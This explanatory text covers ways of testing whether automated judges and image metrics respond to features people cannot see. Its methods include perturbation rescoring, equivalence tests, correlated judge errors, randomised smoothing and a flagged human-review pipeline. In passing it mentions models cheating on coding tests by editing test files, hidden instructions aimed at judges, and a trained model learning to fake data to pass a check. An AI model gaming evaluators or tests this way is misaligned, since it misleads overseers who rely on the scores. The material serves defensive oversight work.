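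| Picture | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First score | 6 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 6.7 |
| Same file again | 6 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 6.7 |
| JPEG copy | 6 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 6.3 |

The mean hardly changes, but picture 3 falls from 9 to 5. Inconsistent scoring is unlikely to explain that drop, because no score changed by more than one point when the evaluator scored the same files twice.

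The fall is a reason to investigate picture 3, but it doesn't prove that the picture contained a hidden pattern. The picture may include small print that the compression blurred, in which case people might mark the copy down too. Or the 9 may be right and the 5 wrong, because the evaluator reacts badly to traces of compression. Other changes can help separate these possibilities. If a slight resize and a two-pixel crop also bring the score down to about 5, the 9 probably depended on fine detail. If they leave it at 9, the compression itself probably caused the fall. People should also check that the two versions look the same to them, since the test assumes this.

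In a large batch, some scores will fall by chance. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, allow for this by sending each original prompt twice and calculating the *excess*:

excess = share of verdicts that the change alters − share that a plain repeat alters

If a judge changes 14 verdicts in 100 when the input is altered and 6 in 100 when the same input is judged again, the excess is 8 in 100. Lukassen and colleagues call a judge biased only if the whole 95% interval for the excess is above 5 in 100. For tests that add a note about the author's identity, they also include a control note describing the author as a software engineer, which shows how much adding any note affects the verdict.

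One study tested seven ordinary model judges and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. All eight typed models changed verdicts when the two answers swapped places, while the ordinary judges released in 2026 hardly did. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical typed model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. People might also prefer a calm answer to an angry one, so a result like this should be compared with human judgments before anyone calls it a perceptual asymmetry.

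Overseers can run such tests with a free tool from the research organisation RAND, described in *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026). The tool generates altered versions of outputs, lets a person accept or reject each one, and reports how often a judge gives the expected score. Dev, Sloan and colleagues tried it with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges. The table shows the average for the four judges on three benchmarks.

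| Change | Student essays, marked 1 to 6 | Harmful content, yes or no | Security misuse, mostly yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (scored repeatedly) | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Blank lines | 35.0% | 61.7% | 72.5% |
| Extra spaces within lines | 52.5% | 55.0% | 82.5% |
| Indentation | 40.0% | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that no judge was reliable on every benchmark, and that layout affects judges more than wording does. The evidence for the conclusion about layout is weak. On the security benchmark, paraphrasing did more harm than any change of layout. On the essays, the judges gave the expected mark 35% of the time after blank lines were added, but only 37.5% of the time on unaltered text, so the low score may have nothing to do with the blank lines. The researchers also used only ten samples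 from each of these benchmarks and call the results preliminary. The test is cheap enough to repeat on a larger scale, since by the paper's figures all the essay tests together cost between about 4 cents and 2 dollars per judge.

Rescoring an altered copy misses any feature that survives the change. A paraphrased answer still carries the label "written by an expert", and a JPEG copy of an image keeps the original's exaggerated contrast. In Crawford and colleagues' experiments, small crops, flips and colour shifts undid most alterations that exploited one model's quirks, but very few that exploited features other models share.

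A judge that gives every answer a 7 would pass any test built on changes that should not affect the score, so an overseer also needs to test changes that should. The RAND tool does this by rewriting answers so that they clearly break the rubric. On the security benchmark, the judges reversed their verdicts in only half of these cases. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) likewise calls for separate evidence of how a judge treats cloned answers and whether it is useful for the task. One of its studies passed every clone test but failed both strict tests of usefulness.

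### Showing people the same change

To show that a change affects the evaluator but not people, researchers have to give both the same pairs. The human responses need an equivalence test. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain the usual procedure, two one-sided tests, in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*. One test checks whether the data rule out a difference above a chosen margin, and the other checks whether they rule out a difference below minus that margin. At the 5% level, both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between those limits.

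Suppose people will rate both versions of each output, and a difference of less than 0.30 points is too small to matter. From a pilot study, the researchers expect the differences to have a standard deviation of 1.0. They want an 80% chance of establishing equivalence if people really see no difference. The number of pairs they need is roughly

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 1.0² / 0.30² ≈ 95

The 1.645 comes from the 5% level, and the 1.282 comes from the 80% power, which leaves a 10% chance of failing in each direction. With 95 pairs, the standard error is about 0.10 and the 90% interval extends 0.17 either side of the average. The interval therefore fits inside the margin only if the average is within 0.13 of zero, which happens 80% of the time if the true difference is zero. An exact calculation, described in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*, raises the number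 of pairs needed by only one or two.

The plan is sensitive to its assumptions. Halving the margin from 0.30 to 0.15 raises the number of pairs needed from 95 to about 380. If the true difference is 0.10 instead of zero, the chance of success with 95 pairs and the original margin falls to about 61%, even though 0.10 is well within that margin.

If people's average difference is −0.05, with a 90% interval from −0.22 to 0.12, the researchers can claim equivalence. If the judge's scores for the same pairs also rise by 1.2 points on average, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 1.5, the researchers have found a perceptual asymmetry. With only 20 pairs and the same average, the human interval would run from about −0.44 to 0.34. The difference would still be "not significant", but it could be larger than the margin.

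There is no formula for choosing the margin. Tomek and colleagues advise basing it on the consequences of being wrong, and stating and justifying it prominently. A margin of 0.30 is too large if a rise of 0.2 points would move many outputs across the pass mark.

To find out whether a label sways people who see only one version, researchers can show each version to a separate group and use the formulas for independent groups in *Equivalence Tests*. With the same margin and a standard deviation of 1.0 within each group, this takes about 190 ratings per group, or 380 in all. The larger limitation is that someone has to think of a change before anyone can test it, so a paired experiment can't find a feature that nobody suspects.

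### Comparing evaluators that respond to different things

A second evaluator can alert overseers to possible problems that nobody has thought of, if it differs enough from the first. In *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality metrics*, Siniukov, Kulikov and Vatolin (2022) processed pictures to raise their scores on one of four image metrics, then asked 531 people which version looked better. LPIPS, which compares pictures using a neural network, scored the processed version higher in 90% of cases, while people chose it in 32%. For DISTS, another learned metric, the figures were 74% and 22%.

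Other metrics generally fell when the target metric rose, and the simple measures PSNR and SSIM revealed the manipulation best. However, PSNR and SSIM match human opinion too poorly to replace the learned metrics, so an overseer can use a gap between the two kinds of metric to choose which pictures to show people, but not to decide which metric is right.

DISTS did not fall when the processing targeted LPIPS, possibly because the two have similar structures. The same problem affects panels of model judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer for each of 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth

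k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. Here φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. No number of judges with that correlation could be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong about 9% of the time.

Using more capable judges may make the problem worse. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies. Together, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also report that more accurate or more capable models make more similar mistakes.

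These studies measured ordinary mistakes, so they don't directly establish that judges share hidden sensitivities. But classifiers trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features, and language models from different companies favor machine-written text. Xu and colleagues also compared the internal directions that lower scores in three judges from different families and found similarities of 0.47 to 0.62, where unrelated directions would give about 0.

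*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an error shared by every judge shifts the panel's average without causing any disagreement. Agreement among similar judges is therefore weak evidence that no hidden feature is influencing their verdict.

Mixing stronger and weaker judges helps somewhat in revealing suspicious outputs. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of leading commercial models and small open ones had a correlation of only 0.07. A panel of six commercial and five open judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, compared with 1.9 for the six alone. But its majority verdict was slightly less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok together (91.5% versus 93.3%). The best panel for revealing suspicious outputs may therefore differ from the best panel for verdicts, and an overseer can use one for each. A completely different kind of evaluator,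 such as a program that runs code or checks sums, is probably even better at revealing suspicious outputs.

### Averaging over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing can guarantee that no sufficiently small change will alter a verdict. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, make many copies of a picture, add independent random noise to each, and let the classifier label them all. The most common label becomes the verdict. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the leading label has a probability of at least p_A and every other label has at most p_B, the verdict can't change within a radius of

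R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two positions are 1.28 and −1.28, and R is 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32.

The guarantee works because a small change to the picture shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, which limits how many votes the leading label can lose. In this example, after a change of size 0.16, that label still has at least 74% of the votes. At 0.32, the guaranteed share falls to 50% and the guarantee ends.

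Goodfellow and colleagues found with altered digits that random noise is a poor defence when it is no larger than the change it is meant to guard against. Smoothing uses far more noise. A σ of 0.25 moves a typical pixel by tens of brightness levels out of 255, which masks a faint pattern. The classifier must be trained on noisy pictures to cope, and it still loses accuracy. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers labelled 67% of ImageNet photographs correctly with σ at 0.25, but only 44% at 1.0.

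R measures the total size of a change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value (on a scale from 0 to 1). A radius of 0.32 covers a change of about 8 brightness levels to each of 100 values. But changing every value in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels by one level, the smallest change an image file can store, gives a size of about 1.5, so the guarantee in this example doesn't cover it.

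The method is also slow. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each ImageNet photograph, which took 110 seconds. At that speed, one graphics card would need almost 13 days for 10,000 photographs. Using 100 copies takes 0.15 seconds and can still give a smoothed verdict, but no useful radius. With that many copies, the method gave no verdict on 12% of photographs. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the time required the method's main weakness.

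Evaluators that return a score can use the median score over the noisy copies. In *Stochastic BIQA*, Shumitskaya, Pautov and colleagues (2024) did this for five image-quality metrics with 2,000 copies per picture, which increased the processing time about 300-fold. On one collection, plain smoothing lowered the metrics' correlation with human ratings by 0.25. Removing some of the noise before scoring reduced that loss to 0.06. The score was then guaranteed to stay within a range about 1% as wide as the metric's full range for changes to the picture of up to 0.06.

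Smoothing can be adapted to other evaluators. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses another model to group written answers by meaning so that a program can count them as votes. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats a reward model's choice between two responses as a two-way classification. But the guarantees for text are narrow. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), a safety detector based on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of about two changed tokens.

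A certificate also doesn't establish that a verdict is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a picture altered before it reaches the evaluator can still receive one. The guarantee may then apply to the wrong label. They add that the usual certificates are unlikely to cover rotations or shifts of the whole picture. A feature that survives noise, such as strong contrast, can still decide a smoothed verdict. Cullen and colleagues argue that only the absence of a certificate is reliable information. An overseer therefore has another reason to look at the picture when certification fails, and shouldn't skip it just because certification succeeds.

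### Training a judge to use what people can see

Developers can also train the judge to rely more on visible evidence. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied judges that evaluate answers about pictures. These judges often prefer a plausible answer that contradicts the picture. For example, an answer might describe three red cups when the picture clearly shows two blue ones, and still score highly for its fluent reasoning.

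Researchers gave automated judges a correct answer and a copy with a mistake about a detail in the picture. One judge, Flex-Judge, failed to prefer the correct answer in 23.5% of cases. The researchers also asked it directly about the detail. In 9.4% of all cases, it got the detail wrong too, so it had misread the picture. In the other 14.1%, it got the detail right but ignored it when judging. An overseer who tested only whether the judge could read the picture would miss this second group, which makes up more than half of the failures.

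Park and colleagues trained a judge, Perception-Judge, on 3,000 examples, each with three answers: a correct one, a copy with a wrong colour, number or position, and a copy that also had faulty reasoning. The judge had to rank them in that order. The reward was 1 for the right order, 0 for the reverse, and one-third or two-thirds for orders in between. After training, the judge failed in 14.3% of cases instead of 23.5%. Misreadings fell to 6.7%, and cases where it ignored what it had seen fell to 7.6%.

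The judge's improved agreement with people is harder to credit to the new data. On a broad benchmark, the correlation between its scores and human ones rose from 0.404 to 0.466. A separate comparison used 10,000 training examples per run. With the same kind of reward, ordinary preference data raised the correlation to 0.454 and the new data raised it to 0.458. Ranking all three answers raised it to 0.476. So most of the gain came from further training of any suitable kind, and the ranking contributed more than the visual mistakes did.

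The training teaches a judge to notice visible mistakes, but Park and colleagues did not test whether it also stops the judge from responding to patterns that people can't see. Perception-Judge still fails in about one case in seven, and Park and colleagues recommend using such judges to support decisions, with human review where the stakes are high.

### A pipeline for 10,000 outputs

Because each test misses something, it makes sense to run the ones that need few resources on everything and have people review what those tests flag. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for catching models that cheat on programming problems, combines hidden tests, model judges, a check for edited test files, and human review.

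Suppose an organisation uses a model judge to mark 10,000 laboratory reports, with a pass mark of 7 out of 10. It first saves each original file, the exact text the judge received and the judge's version. It also logs every verdict the software could not read and the score the software used instead, because an overseer might otherwise mistake a default score for a judgement. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats these failures and substitutions as part of a judge's reliability. The figures in this example are invented.

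| Step | Applied to | Extra work | Reports flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare each file with its page and clean up characters | All 10,000 | No judge calls | 20 |
| Score again, once unaltered and once paraphrased | All 10,000 | 20,000 judge calls | 250 |
| Run a program that recalculates the tables | All 10,000 | No judge calls | 200 |
| Human marking | 400 flagged reports and 300 others | About 58 hours | |

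The file check comes first because hidden text would distort every later score. In the second step, 100 reports cross the pass mark when the judge scores them again unaltered, and 250 cross it after paraphrasing. Chance may therefore explain about 100 of the 250 flags, and the excess of 150 is 1.5 in 100 reports. The third step flags the reports where the program and the judge disagree most. Some reports appear on more than one list, so there are 400 to review in total. The organisation leaves out smoothing because a guarantee against changes to about two tokens isn't worth thousands of judge calls per report.

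Reviewers mark the 400 flagged reports mixed with 300 chosen at random from the rest, without knowing which are which or seeing the judge's scores. Because they can't perceive a hidden feature, their marks don't depend on it. If the gap between their marks and the judge's has a standard deviation of 1.5, the 300 random reports are enough to estimate the average gap to within about 0.17 points. That is precise enough to reveal a feature that raises most scores by half a point, but not one that adds three points to 1% of reports, which would move the average by only 0.03. Only the automated flags have much chance of catching a feature that rare.

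When reviewers consistently disagree with the judge about a group of reports, the team looks for what those reports have in common. It then makes versions of them with and without the suspected feature and runs the paired experiment with about 95 pairs. If the team runs its own judge, it can also examine the judge's activations, which may respond to cues that its explanations leave out.

The organisation should decide before scoring begins what will make it stop. Stopping means that it no longer accepts reports on the judge's score alone and no longer trains any model on those scores. Reasonable triggers would be:

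- The 95% interval for the excess lies entirely above 5 in 100.
- In the random sample, the judge's lead over the reviewers is at least half a point larger than it was on a small trusted set marked beforehand.
- During training, the judge's scores rise while the reviewers' marks fall.
- The software can't read more than 1% of the verdicts.

None of these applies in the example, where the interval for the excess is about 1.1 to 1.9 in 100. One confirmed hidden instruction to the judge wouldn't stop the whole process, but the organisation should hold every report from the same source until someone has checked it.

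Sometimes a feature that only the machine detects is a good reason for the verdict. Suppose the judge marks down 40 reports that reviewers think are fine, and the scores recover when the team rounds off the last digit of every measurement, which reviewers ignore. The judge may have detected an unnatural pattern in those digits, which can be a sign of invented data. The team therefore checks the 40 reports, and 40 others, against the laboratories' original records. The records contradict 30 of the marked-down reports and 2 of the others.

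The team should make the feature a separate, named check with a published error rate. Removing it from the judge would lose a useful warning, and leaving it inside a general quality score would hide the reason for a low mark. Ten of the 40 reports were honest, so a person should consult the records before anyone is penalised. The team should also keep the check out of any training reward, because a model trained to pass it could learn to invent data with more natural last digits.
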